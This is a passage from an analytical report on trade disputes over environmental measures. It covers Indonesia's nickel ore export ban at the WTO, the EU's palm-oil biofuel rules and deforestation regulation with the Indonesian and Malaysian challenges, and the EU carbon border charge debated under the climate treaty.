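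Indonesia's shortage argument failed on timing. The ban had no end date, so it was hardly temporary. Indonesia said that nickel was essential to its future battery industry, but conceded that battery production had not started when the panel began work. The panel held that a country may restrict exports to carry an existing industry through a temporary need, but not to create a new one. *Risky Futures* objects that this lets industrial countries protect the factories they have while denying poorer countries the means to acquire any. This is a reasonable criticism of the rule, although the same restriction had also failed when China defended it. India had a similar problem when it defended its solar domestic content rules by citing possible future shortages.

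The figures that the WTO panel used to weigh the environmental argument are the best available test of it:

| Nickel ore, million tonnes | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 61.0 | 52.7 | −8.3 |
| Exported | 30.2 | 0 | −30.2 |
| Used in Indonesia | 21.6 | 43.5 | +21.9 |

Mining fell by 14% in the first year of the full ban, but domestic use doubled, which made up for nearly three-quarters of the lost exports. Indonesia expected mining to rise as new smelters opened. The regulations that imposed the ban mentioned securing ore for those smelters and adding value to exports, but not conservation.

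The panel found no evidence that removing foreign buyers had reduced illegal mining, but it could not rule this out, and it accepted that the ban might help enforce the environmental duty. It noted that paragraph (d), unlike paragraph (g), does not formally require limits on domestic users, which is probably why Indonesia chose it. The lack of such limits still counted against the claim that the ban was meant to slow extraction, and the panel rejected the defence because Indonesia had not shown that the ban was necessary. Indonesia had also invoked its permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, a principle that developing countries championed at the UN in the 1970s. The panel replied that Indonesia must exercise that sovereignty within its WTO obligations.

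The ban has succeeded as industrial policy. Foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters, and by 2024 Indonesia produced 59.7% of the world's nickel, according to S&P Global (2025). But it looks poor as environmental policy. Cotula (2026), in *Commodities and Sustainability in International Trade Treaties*, cites reports of deforestation, land seizures and contaminated water, and notes that the smelters run on coal.

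### Where the nickel case stands

The panel ruled for the EU on 30 November 2022. Eight days later Indonesia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so the ruling is not binding and the ban remains. In July 2023 the EU opened a consultation on retaliating anyway, under a regulation it had amended for this situation. The European Commission's *Information gathering on the Indonesian export ban and domestic processing requirement* estimated the direct harm at about €350 million and named steel as a likely target. The EU had imposed no such measures by September 2025, when the two sides finished negotiating a trade agreement.

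The EU and Indonesia signed their free trade agreement on 21 November 2026. The EU imported €18.7 billion of goods from Indonesia in 2025, according to Euronews' *European Union and Indonesia sign free trade deal after decade of talks* (2026). The estimated direct harm is about 2% of that, so the incentive to settle is clear. Indonesia wants the agreement to enter into force on 1 January 2027, but as of early December neither side had completed ratification, according to Antara News' *RI urges EU not to impose new barriers on businesses under IEU-CEPA* (2026).

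Under the agreement, the EU could bring the nickel case again. The agreement incorporates Article XI of the GATT, which the panel found the ore ban breaches, and neither side can block its dispute procedure, according to the European Commission's *Key elements of the EU-Indonesia Trade Agreement and Investment Protection Agreement*. Indonesia therefore could not stall the case as it did at the WTO, by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear cases. Cotula reports that the agreement also prohibits export duties, but with exceptions for the stage of mineral processing before smelting and for certain Indonesian measures in place in 2025. If these exceptions cover raw ore, Indonesia could replace the ban with an export tax high enough to keep most of the ore in the country.

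### Are the positions consistent?

"Who decides" explains the two treaties well, because developing countries wanted strict rules on waste and genetically modified seeds and sought them in negotiations where every government could take part. But "Who decides" does not explain the restrictions they defended at the WTO. Brazil, China and Indonesia consulted the affected countries no more than the United States had consulted India about shrimp, and Indonesia used the gap in the appeals system to avoid a ruling against it.

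A principle about territory fits more of these cases. Nigeria was keeping poison out of its own soil, Brazil's tyres bred mosquitoes in Brazil, and the ruined hillsides were in China and Indonesia, whereas the American bans concerned nets on the high seas and in other countries' waters. A government can consistently hold that it may restrict trade to prevent harm at home but not to change how people fish elsewhere. This position is respectable and close to the one the first tuna panel took. But it leaves little room for harm that crosses borders or falls on no particular country, and the Appellate Body abandoned a strict version of it in the turtle case.

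Commercial interest often predicts a government's position better than either principle. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which exported grain, sided with the United States. India wanted to import scrap metal and never ratified the waste ban. Mexico had fought the tuna embargo, but it joined the United States and the EU against China's quotas.

Environmental protection looks more like a pretext in the mineral cases than in the American ones. The United States held its own tuna boats and shrimp trawlers to limits broadly like those it demanded of foreigners. Indonesian smelters faced no limit on the ore they could buy, and China's domestic caps did not offset the advantage that its export quotas gave Chinese buyers. Indonesia's nickel ban is therefore a clearer example of green protectionism than the tuna and shrimp restrictions that Mexico and India complained of.

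Indonesia can fairly say that it never hid its industrial aims, that today's rich countries used similar methods when they were poor, and that the cost fell on European steelmakers and not on smallholders. These arguments support letting poor countries restrict exports to industrialise. They do not depend on the environment, and Indonesia's case would be more credible without the conservation claim. On 30 November 2026, nine days after Indonesia signed the trade agreement, its foreign minister warned in The Hague that EU policies such as the deforestation rules should not undermine the access it had just won.

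## Indonesia and Malaysia against the EU's palm oil and deforestation rules

Indonesia and Malaysia produce more than 80% of the world's palm oil, and two EU laws restrict what they can sell. The Renewable Energy Directive of 2018 (RED II) stops palm oil diesel from counting towards the EU's renewable energy targets by 2030. The EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) of 2023 will keep palm oil and six other commodities off the EU market if they come from recently deforested land. The two governments challenged RED II at the WTO and have fought the EUDR mainly through diplomacy.

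### Indirect land-use change

Suppose a German mill stops selling rapeseed oil to a margarine factory and sells it to a diesel refinery instead. The factory still needs oil, so it buys palm oil, and a planter in Borneo drains a swamp forest to meet the extra demand. The switch to biofuel has released a great deal of carbon, even though nothing has changed in the German rapeseed field. Economists call this indirect land-use change (ILUC). The European Commission (2024) argues that it can cause fuels made from food and feed crops to increase emissions instead of cutting them. Nobody can trace a particular tank of diesel to the hectare cleared because of it, so estimates come from economic models, and they vary widely.

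RED II lets each EU country count food-crop fuels towards its targets only up to 7% of the energy used in road and rail transport. For fuels from crops that it classes as high risk, a country could count no more than it used in 2019, and that amount must fall to zero by 2030. Companies may still sell palm diesel, but they have little reason to, because the targets create most of the demand. Growers can avoid the phase-out if their oil is certified as low ILUC risk, for example by showing that it came from higher yields or abandoned land.

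### Why the test caught palm and not soy

The Commission set the classification test in a regulation of March 2019. A crop is high risk if it meets two conditions. Its global area must have grown by more than 1% a year since 2008, and by more than 100,000 hectares. In addition, more than 10% of the expansion must have gone into land that stores a lot of carbon, calculated like this:

*weighted share = (share into forest + 2.6 × share into peatland) ÷ productivity factor*

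Peat counts 2.6 times as much as forest because draining it releases more carbon than felling a forest. The productivity factor, 2.5 for palm and 1 for soy and rapeseed, credits crops that yield more energy per hectare and so need less land.

| | Threshold | Palm | Soy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world area per year | over 1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Hectares added per year | over 100,000 | 702,500 | 3,183,500 |
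| Share of expansion into forest | | 45% | 8% |
| Share of expansion into peatland | | 23% | none |
| Weighted share | over 10% | 42% | 8% |

For palm, the result is (45 + 2.6 × 23) ÷ 2.5, or about 42%. Soy was expanding over a much larger area and easily met the first condition, but it fell two percentage points short on the second. Palm was therefore the only crop on the list.

### Malaysia's case

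The panel that heard Malaysia's complaint (DS600) reported in March 2024. Malaysia argued that the EU had invented the high-risk category to justify an earlier decision to keep palm oil out. In April 2017 the European Parliament had called for an end to palm biofuel, preferably by 2020, and had suggested oils from "domestically cultivated rape and sunflower seeds" as alternatives. In January 2018 it voted to stop counting palm fuel from 2021, without excluding any other crop. The Commission's trade department warned that this would be hard to defend at the WTO.

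In the WTO panel report, *Certain Measures Concerning Palm Oil and Oil Palm Crop-Based Biofuels* (2024), two of the three panellists found that Malaysia had not substantiated its claim of "protectionism in the cover of environmental protection". They read the mention of rape and sunflower as an example of oils that do not grow in the tropics. They also noted that the final law, unlike the Parliament's proposal, used a formula that applied to every crop and might later restrict crops other than oil palm.

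The majority also accepted that limiting emissions from ILUC was a legitimate aim, even though the farming takes place outside the EU. It found that the phase-out was no more trade-restrictive than necessary and fell within both environmental paragraphs of Article XX. Malaysia had proposed six less restrictive alternatives, but the majority accepted none of them. One was the approach the EU planned for its deforestation law, which Malaysian ministers were by then campaigning against.

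The EU lost on how it had run the scheme:

- It had not reviewed its crop data in time, so palm growers could be stuck with a rating based on old clearing.
- The rules for certifying palm oil as low risk were so deficient that growers had no workable way out of the phase-out.
- It had not notified other WTO members of the proposed rules or organised a process for their comments.

The first two faults amounted to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination under the chapeau. The EU could therefore keep its policy if it ran the scheme better, as in the shrimp case.

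Malaysia did better against France. France taxes fuel distributors less if they blend in more biofuel, but it had stopped counting palm-based fuel towards that reduction. The panel found that this taxed palm fuel more heavily than competing rapeseed and soybean fuels "so as to afford protection to domestic production". That phrase is a legal test of a tax's design and effects, so the finding does not prove what French legislators intended. It still goes further than any finding against the United States over tuna or shrimp.

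### The dissent

The third panellist concluded that the EU's phase-out included "an element of protectionism" and was a disguised restriction on trade. The dissent gave more weight to the Parliament's words in 2017, to the EU's long record of anti-dumping duties on biodiesel, and to who would gain. It cited a working paper from Kiel by Delzeit and colleagues, whose model showed rapeseed as the main beneficiary of the palm phase-out. (In a separate case in August 2025, another panel upheld several of Indonesia's claims against EU anti-subsidy duties on biodiesel, as Reuters' *WTO panel backs Indonesia on several counts in biodiesel row with EU* (2025) reported.)

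The dissenter also thought it arbitrary to single out palm when soy seemed to carry a similar risk. Multiplying each crop's expansion by its weighted share gives about 295,000 hectares a year for palm and 255,000 for soy. Malaysia's expert, Matthias Finkbeiner, argued that the atmosphere responds to absolute amounts like these, not to percentages.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If European refiners buy one more tonne of oil, the damage depends on how much of the land needed to grow it comes from forest, not on the size of the worldwide crop. A formula based on shares is therefore a sensible way to estimate that damage.

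The productivity factor is easier to attack. Delzeit and colleagues thought the EU had been very generous to soy, which yields far less oil per hectare than rapeseed although both have a factor of 1. They cite one study in which palm yields 4.45 tonnes of biofuel per hectare, rapeseed 1 and soy 0.36. With those numbers in the EU's formula, palm would have scored about 24% and soy about 22%, making both high risk. The EU can answer that oil is only about a fifth of the soybean and most of the rest becomes animal feed, so it would be unfair to blame the oil for all the land. That is reasonable, but it means a debatable accounting choice kept soy off the high-risk list.

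The policy may also fail to protect forests, a problem that neither side's legal argument fully addresses. If rapeseed replaces palm in fuel tanks, food companies may buy the palm oil instead. Delzeit and colleagues estimated that the extra soy and rapeseed would need more than three times the area saved by growing less palm, and some of the extra soy might well replace forest in Brazil.

### Indonesia's case

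The panel in Indonesia's complaint (DS593) reported on 10 January 2025 and reached much the same result. Both sides said they had won. In AFP's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025), a trade official said the panel had found largely for the EU, apart from deficiencies in how the EU had prepared, published and administered the measures. Indonesia stressed that the EU had treated its palm fuel less favourably than European rapeseed and sunflower fuel and imported soy fuel. But experts quoted in The Jakarta Post's *RI victory in CPO case at WTO may mean little in practice* (2025) warned that the outcome would depend on what the EU did next.

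WTO members adopted the report on 24 February 2025. At that meeting, the EU argued that it was not regulating other countries' territory, because emissions anywhere affect the climate everywhere (European External Action Service, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025*, 2025). The Appellate Body had found the same kind of link between migrating turtles and American waters, but for carbon dioxide the link has no obvious limit. The EU also complained that the panel had defined "product characteristics" too broadly when it applied the TBT Agreement to rules about land use. If later panels use the same definition, more process-based measures will have to meet that agreement's tests.

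### What the EU did to comply

The EU had until 1 January 2026 to comply with the ruling in Malaysia's case. In a status report to the WTO, the European Union (2025) said it was reviewing its crop data and that France was working on its tax as part of a wider reform. It also pointed to certification rules it had adopted in June 2022, well before the panel reported.

For the data review, the Commission published a report by the consultancy Guidehouse on 20 January 2026 and concluded, awkwardly for the EU, that soy was high risk too, according to OFI Magazine's *European Commission moves to phase out palm and soya-based biofuels by 2030* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 10.4.2026* (2026) would then have changed the test by counting expansion from 2014 instead of 2008 and cutting palm's productivity factor to 2.2. It would also have phased out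 soy along with palm, reducing the countable amount of high-risk fuel in equal steps from 57.1% of the 2019 level in 2026 to zero in 2030.

Without waiting for this, Indonesia asked the WTO in March 2026 for permission to retaliate. The EU objected to the amount and sent the request to arbitration, which prevents Indonesia from retaliating while the arbitrators work. The EU also said it regretted that Indonesia had made the request even though the EU had offered an agreement on the order of the next steps, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026). In June, the two sides agreed on a procedure for appealing any further ruling on compliance.

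The European Parliament vetoed the Commission's regulation on 8 July. Biofuels International's *European Parliament urged to safeguard the EU's strategic soy supply chains* (2026) reported that lobbies for European biodiesel makers and oilseed crushers had asked it to. Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2026) gives technical reasons: the 2019 rules require data since 2008, and the Commission had not allowed for soy grown as a second crop on land already in use. But it also lists the soy classification's costs to European businesses: about €36 million for soy farmers, €120 million for crushers and up to €1.3 billion for the biodiesel industry.

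Some of the Parliament's reasoning about soy is hard to reconcile with the treatment of palm. The Parliament called a single worldwide classification of soy disproportionate because soy grown in Europe does not drive deforestation. It wanted low-risk status for soy from Europe and from countries with equivalent safeguards. Malaysian growers could make a similar request. In 2017 the Parliament welcomed an increase in Malaysia's primary forest since 1990, yet the test classifies palm oil the same way wherever it is grown. The 2026 resolution calls palm's classification "uncontested", although it cites the two WTO disputes in which Indonesia and Malaysia contested it.

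Transport & Environment, a campaign group that favoured phasing out soy, warned that the veto could expose the EU to Indonesian sanctions worth billions a year, according to Biofuels International's *EU Parliament biofuels blunder could expose EU to billions a year* (2026). The amount is an interested party's guess, but the legal risk is real, since the panels had found discrimination partly because the EU's data was out of date. The Parliament blocked the update while asking for palm's phase-out to continue.

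### How the deforestation regulation works

The EUDR covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them, such as chocolate and tyres. A company may sell a product in the EU only if nobody cleared forest for farming on the land it came from after 31 December 2020 and the producers obeyed their own country's laws. These conditions apply to each product, rather than to a crop as a whole through a formula, and they also apply to European beef and timber.

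The company that first brings the goods to market has to do three things:

1. Collect information, including the coordinates of every plot where the commodity grew. For plots of more than four hectares it needs the outline of the plot, not just a single point (cattle are an exception).
2. Assess the risk that some of the goods break the rules, and reduce that risk until it is negligible, for example through audits or satellite checks.
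3. File a due diligence statement in an EU database before selling the goods.

The Commission rates countries as low, standard or high risk. National authorities must check 1% of the companies that buy from low-risk countries, 3% of those that buy from standard-risk countries and 9% of those that buy from high-risk countries. Companies that buy only from low-risk countries can skip the second step. In the first ratings, in May 2025, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil were standard risk. Every EU country was low risk, as were the United States, China, India, Thailand and Vietnam. Only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia were rated high risk, because of international sanctions.

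The demand for coordinates is hardest on small farms. Smallholders have about 40% of Indonesia's oil palm area. A farmer usually sells fruit to a local collector, who mixes it with other farmers' fruit and takes it to a mill within a day or two, before it spoils. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 farmers who supply a mill have mapped their plots. If the mill presses all the fruit together, none of the oil can go to the EU. The mill can run a separate line for mapped fruit, but it may be cheaper to stop buying from the other 300 farmers.

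### The objections and the EU's answers

Indonesia and Malaysia argue that poor smallholders will lose their buyers because they lack maps and land papers, even if they have never cleared forest. The EU replies that the legal duty falls on the importing company, that farmers can record the location of a small plot as a single point on a mobile phone, and that it pays for mapping and training. The legal duty does fall on the importer, but this gives farmers little protection, because an importer who faces a fine will demand the maps and papers from them or buy elsewhere.

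Indonesia treats much of its plantation mapping as confidential and objected, on grounds of data sovereignty, to giving a foreign authority the locations of its farms. The EU answers that it needs coordinates to compare plots with satellite images, that the database holding them is not open to the public, and that European privacy law protects personal data. Companies can already buy detailed satellite pictures of any plantation, so the secrecy argument is weak for large estates, but farmers with disputed land titles have more reason to worry about who sees the locations of their plots.

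**National certification.** Both countries have official schemes, Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil (ISPO) and Malaysian Sustainable Palm Oil (MSPO), and want the EU to accept their certificates as proof. The EU lets companies use them as evidence in a risk assessment but not as a substitute for it. Its case is better against ISPO, which allows companies to clear some forest if they have a permit, whereas the EUDR forbids it even when it is legal. It is weaker against MSPO, whose current standard bars oil from natural forest converted after 31 December 2019, a year earlier than the EU's own cut-off. Malaysia could reasonably ask why the EU does not at least recognise the parts of the scheme that match. There is a precedent in timber, where the EUDR accepts Indonesia's export licences as proof that wood is legal, though not that it is deforestation-free. (Voluntary certificates from industry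 bodies get no automatic pass either.)

**Country ratings.** The governments object that the EU alone decides the ratings. The EU answers that it applies published criteria to every country, including its own members, and that a standard rating does not exclude any country from its market. Malaysia complained that the first ratings relied on old forest data, a fault similar to the one the WTO panels had found in the biofuel rules. Ratings based on sanctions also do not measure deforestation.

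### Letters, a task force and two delays

Exporting countries started to organise before the law was final. In January 2023 Malaysia's commodities minister, Fadillah Yusof, said the country might stop selling palm oil to the EU, but it never did. In May the Indonesian and Malaysian ministers travelled to Brussels together. Seventeen governments from Latin America, Africa and Asia, including Brazil, Ghana, Indonesia and Malaysia, wrote to the heads of the EU institutions that September. They called the regulation a one-size-fits-all model that ignored local conditions and national laws, and said the rating system was discriminatory and punitive.

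The ministers' trip led to a joint task force of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Commission, which first met in Jakarta in August 2023. It discussed smallholders, certification, traceability, forest data and privacy, which largely matched the objections above. Because the EU had already adopted the regulation, the task force could influence guidance and training but not the cut-off date or the need for coordinates. In the shrimp case the Appellate Body asked for serious negotiation before enforcement, and the EU can argue that it has met that standard because the rules do not yet apply. To the exporting governments, the talks looked more like a consultation on a decision the EU had already made.

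Indonesia also raised the rules in its trade talks with the EU but did not get an exemption. Malaysia's trade talks with the EU, stalled since 2012, resumed in January 2025.

What the exporters got was time:

| EU decision | Start for larger firms | Start for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| First delay, December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
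| Second delay, December 2025 | 30 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

Indonesia and Malaysia can claim only part of the credit for the delays. Most EU agriculture ministers had called for changes to the rules by the spring of 2024, and the United States asked for a delay that May. When the Commission proposed the first postponement in October, it cited the concerns of trading partners. For the second, it cited fears that its own database could not handle the traffic. It announced that plan on 23 September 2025, the day it finished its trade negotiations with Indonesia. It later proposed keeping the original date for larger firms, but EU governments and the Parliament insisted on another year for everyone.

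Europeans also gained more from the simplifications that came with the second delay. Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries who sell their own produce in the EU can now file a single declaration and give a postal address instead of coordinates. In practice, most of them are European. An Indonesian smallholder with two hectares of palm still needs coordinates for the plot.

By autumn 2026, the EU had not delayed the rules a third time. *EUDR 2026* (2026), an article by SCS Global Services, which sells certification, reports that a Commission review in May kept the December start date and estimated a 75% fall in compliance costs. On 30 October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave 30 December as the start date.

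### How well the charge fits

Clearing in both countries has slowed a great deal since the years covered by the data behind the 2019 classification. Satellite estimates put Indonesia's loss of primary forest at about 930,000 hectares in 2016, 200,000 in 2021 and 260,000 in 2024. Malaysia's losses have also fallen sharply. Indonesia stopped issuing new permits in primary forest and on peatland in 2011 and later made the ban permanent, and many big palm oil traders promised to stop buying from cleared land. Low palm oil prices and wet years also helped, so policy explains only part of the decline. The decline supports the governments' claim that they have been acting on their own, and it makes the EU's slowness in updating its data harder to justify. But Indonesia still loses a lot of forest, and losses have been above their 2021 low. Much of the clearing is now for mines, pulpwood plantations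 and state-backed food estates, which a rule about palm oil does not cover.

The charge that the EU's biofuel rules are protectionist has some force, and more since July 2026 than when the panels ruled. The EU had a real scientific reason to worry about palm, particularly on peat. The Commission was also prepared to phase out soy when new data supported doing so, at considerable cost to European biodiesel makers, which a disguised protectionist would be unlikely to do. The Parliament's conduct supports the charge more strongly, and the French tax supports it most. In 2018 the Parliament proposed excluding only palm, and in 2026 it protected soy with arguments about European jobs and imports that it did not extend to palm.

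The EUDR is harder to call a pretext for protectionism. Europe grows no palm oil, cocoa or coffee to protect, and its own cattle farmers and foresters have to comply. European rapeseed growers compete with palm oil and are not covered by the regulation, but rapeseed farming is not clearing tropical forests. The complaints about cost and about rules imposed from outside are much better founded than the charge of protectionism.

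A producer's readiness to comply depends more on its size than on its nationality. Large companies already have maps of their own estates, and Malaysia has built a national system for tracing fruit. Farmers who sell through collectors are the least prepared, and most people in the trade expect smallholders, especially in Asia, to lose access to the EU market, according to FoodNavigator's *Will the EUDR block smallholder farms from Europe?* (2026). But in October Euronews described big palm oil companies as at risk of violations too.

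Companies that can trace only some of their palm oil can sell the rest outside the EU. The EU imported about 2.85 million tonnes of palm oil in the 2025/26 season, just over 5% less than the year before, according to Biofuels International's *EU palm oil imports declined further* (2026). World production is around 80 million tonnes. A trader could ship oil from mapped estates to Rotterdam and everything else to India or China, with little change in how the oil is produced. The regulation would then do very little to protect forests, and smallholders who could not provide a map would still lose their European buyers.

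## The climate treaty's trade clause and the EU carbon border charge

Indonesia and Malaysia fought the EU's palm oil and deforestation rules with WTO law and diplomacy. Countries that sell steel, cement, aluminium or fertiliser to the EU can also cite the UN's climate treaty against CBAM, the EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making those goods. The treaty has included a clause about trade restrictions since it was agreed in 1992, and since 2023 developing countries have been trying to get the annual climate conferences to act on it.

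### Two texts from 1992

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration in June 1992, less than a year after the first tuna panel ruled for Mexico, and its Principle 12 is close to Mexico's position. It calls for an open economic system and repeats the chapeau's language on arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions. It goes further than the GATT by saying that countries should avoid "unilateral actions to deal with environmental challenges outside the jurisdiction of the importing country" and that measures against cross-border or global problems "should, as far as possible, be based on an international consensus". The United States, whose tuna embargo was still in force, recorded its view that trade measures could sometimes be an appropriate way to deal with environmental problems abroad.

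The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which negotiators had finished a month earlier, contains a milder version. Under Article 3.5, the parties should promote an open economic system in which all of them, particularly developing countries, can grow and so deal better with climate change. The article also provides that measures against climate change, including unilateral ones, should not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or serve as hidden barriers to trade. Developing countries had wanted the treaty to open with a set of principles. The United States feared that others would treat these as obligations and secured wording that makes them only a guide for the parties.

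Under Article 3.5, countries that act alone should not discriminate unjustifiably, which implies that they may act alone if they avoid such discrimination. Governments often cite the article as if it ruled out unilateral measures, but only Principle 12 comes close to doing so.

Both texts leave most of the argument open. Carbon dioxide from an Indian steelworks warms Europe as well, so the EU can deny that the problem lies outside its jurisdiction. "As far as possible" leaves room for a government to act alone if it has sought an agreement and failed to get one. Neither text defines "unjustifiable", though WTO tribunals have partly done so. In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body cited Principle 12 when it faulted the United States for not negotiating seriously with the Asian exporters, but it later held that serious negotiations were enough, even if they failed.

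Nobody is likely to get a ruling on what the climate clause means. The Rio Declaration is not a treaty. Article 3.5 belongs to the climate treaty, but it uses "should". One party can take another to the International Court of Justice over the convention only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction, and hardly any have. The yearly conference of the parties (COP) could in theory declare that CBAM breaches the clause, but it decides by consensus, so the EU could block the declaration.

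### How the charge works

Since 2005, power stations and factories in the EU have had to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Heavy industry has received most of its allowances free, because the EU worried about carbon leakage, in which production moves to places where emissions are cheaper. If a Belgian steelworks closes and a dirtier one elsewhere takes its customers, global emissions rise even though Europe's fall. Free allowances reduce that risk, but they also weaken the incentive to cut emissions. The EU designed its carbon border charge, CBAM, to replace them. Under the schedule it adopted in 2023, European producers of the goods CBAM covers lose their free allowances in stages between 2026 and 2034, and the charge on imports rises to match.

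CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but importers can't buy the certificates they need to pay it until February 2027, so its effects on exporters so far have been paperwork and price negotiations. Companies that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year are exempt, except for hydrogen and electricity. Goods from Norway, Switzerland and other countries that belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it are also exempt.

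For most goods, the calculation comes down to this:

*charge = (embedded emissions − benchmark × free share) × EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad*

Embedded emissions are the carbon dioxide released in making the product and its main inputs. The benchmark is the level of emissions for which an efficient European plant gets free allowances. The free share is the percentage of those allowances that the EU still gives out.

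Suppose an Indian mill makes a tonne of steel in a coal-fired blast furnace and emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Take a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes and an EU carbon price of €75, and suppose that the mill has already paid €15 in carbon charges at home. In 2026 the free share is 97.5%, so the importer deducts 1.4 × 0.975, or 1.365 tonnes, and owes certificates for the remaining 0.835. These cost €63. Deducting the €15 leaves €48. If nothing else changed, the charge would grow like this:

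| Year | Free share | Tonnes charged | Cost at €75 | After deducting €15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 0.835 | €63 | €48 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1.479 | €111 | €96 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2.2 | €165 | €150 |

If the steel sells for €650, the charge is about 7% of the price in 2026 and 23% in 2034. The 2034 figure matters more to anyone deciding whether to build a blast furnace, since it would last for decades.

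A European mill with the same emissions would also have to pay for 0.835 tonnes in 2026. The EU's claim to treat foreign and domestic producers equally rests mainly on this match, which holds for most plants but not for unusually clean ones. A European mill that emitted only 1.2 tonnes could sell its 0.165 tonnes of unused free allowances for about €12, while an equally clean foreign mill would owe nothing but have no allowances to sell. This advantage will disappear as the EU phases out free allowances.

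A mill that cannot supply verified emissions figures is charged for its country's default emissions plus a mark-up, which is 10% in 2026 and rises to 30% from 2028 for most goods. In the example, with a default of 2.2 tonnes, the 10% mark-up alone would add €16.50. Large steelmakers can pay for a verifier, but for a small foundry the mark-up may cost more than the charge on the emissions it could realistically avoid.

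### What the exporters say, and the EU's replies

Brazil, South Africa, India and China, large developing countries that negotiate on climate as the BASIC group, have led the opposition to CBAM. *North-South divergences at climate and trade dialogue* (Hong, 2026) reports that South Africa, speaking for the group at UN talks in Bonn in June 2026, argued that measures like CBAM override each country's right under the Paris Agreement to choose its own climate policies, and move money from developing economies to developed ones. The African Group objected that policies against carbon leakage ignore common but differentiated responsibilities. It also pointed out that rich countries subsidise their own green industries on a scale that African governments can't match.

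CBAM affects the BASIC countries differently. India and South Africa make much of their steel with coal and could lose customers. Brazil gets most of its electricity from dams, and some of its mills burn charcoal, so CBAM might help it against dirtier competitors. China sells only a small part of its steel to the EU and has more to fear from other countries adopting similar charges. Britain plans to start its own in January 2027, and TerraDaily reported in 2025 that Canada was also moving ahead with one.

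The EU's broadest reply is that CBAM isn't a unilateral measure. According to Third World Network, it argued at the COP30 conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 that preventing leakage in heavy industry isn't unilateral action, and that the climate treaties give nobody a mandate to assess other parties' policies. The first claim is hard to accept, because the EU adopted the charge by itself and the countries that will bear much of the cost never agreed to it. The EU would do better to argue that Article 3.5 allows unilateral measures and that this one charges the same for a tonne of carbon dioxide whether it is emitted in Europe or India.

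That answer addresses discrimination but not the dispute over responsibility. Charging the same price per tonne treats products equally, but India considers it unequal treatment of countries because Europe industrialised without paying for its emissions. Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the Arab Group said at Bonn that the richest countries had produced about 55% of historical emissions and the 22 Arab states less than 2%. The responsibility argument is strongest for countries like Malawi or Bangladesh. It is weaker for Qatar and Kuwait, whose emissions per head are among the highest in the world, and weaker for China than it was in 1992.

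Leakage is a real risk, although the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. Studies of the EU's carbon market have found little leakage so far, but heavy industry had free allowances throughout that time. The studies therefore don't show what would happen if a mill paid €165 a tonne while its foreign competitors paid nothing.

The motive behind CBAM looks less suspicious than the motive behind the French palm tax, because European producers pay the same carbon price and lose their free allowances in exchange for the charge on their competitors. European steelmakers wanted the charge but fought to keep the allowances too, and lost. The EU's decision to keep the revenue is harder to defend, because the argument for preventing leakage is the same whoever gets the money.

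### Why the poorest countries got no exemption

The European Parliament suggested special treatment for the least developed countries in 2021, before the Commission published its proposal. The Commission chose technical help instead. It argued that an exemption would encourage these countries to build high-carbon industries whose products would later face the charge, and that dirty production might move to exempt countries.

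This reasoning is sound for a large, permanent exemption but much less convincing for a small one, because the least developed countries export very little of what CBAM covers. The main exception when the EU was drafting the law was Mozambique, whose one big aluminium smelter sold mostly to Europe. The EU could have exempted each country's exports up to today's tonnage, which would have left no room for factories to relocate. Trade law was not much of an obstacle either, since Leonelli reads the chapeau as permitting special treatment for poorer countries.

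The 50-tonne threshold depends on the size of the importer, so it doesn't fill the gap. The charge covers ten tonnes that a small African producer sells to a large German wholesaler, but exempts a German workshop that buys 40 tonnes from a huge Chinese mill.

In 2022 the Parliament called for the EU to give the least developed countries at least as much as CBAM raised, to help them cut emissions. The final law promises support but sets aside none of the revenue for it. That omission has badly hurt the EU in the climate talks, where poor countries connect the charge with rich countries' failure to pay what they promised. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that arguments about money affected the debate on trade at Bonn in 2026.

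### Four years of fighting for an agenda item

Developing countries have put much of their effort into procedure. Once an item is on a COP's agenda, the parties have to take it up, and if they don't finish, it normally returns automatically at the next session. An agenda item on trade measures would therefore give CBAM's critics a permanent place to negotiate. Developed countries have blocked such an item since the BASIC group first asked for it at COP28 in Dubai in 2023.

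The critics got one sentence in the COP28 decision in Dubai. According to *Climate and Trade Dialogue* (2026), a paper by the American think tank C2ES, it tells parties to avoid arbitrary, unjustifiable or disguised restrictions on trade as they cooperate, which adds almost nothing to Article 3.5. A renewed request for an agenda item helped delay the opening of COP29 in Baku. Governments there discussed trade as one of the "cross-border impacts" of climate policy, according to SDG Action's *Trade at a turning point*. In Bonn in mid-2025 they moved the issue to the talks on a just transition, which concern protecting workers and communities as economies give up fossil fuels. Down To Earth's *At Bonn climate talks unilateral measures emerge as key flashpoint* describes this as a compromise in which the G77 and the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), a harder-line group that includes India,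 China and Saudi Arabia, dropped their demand for a separate item.

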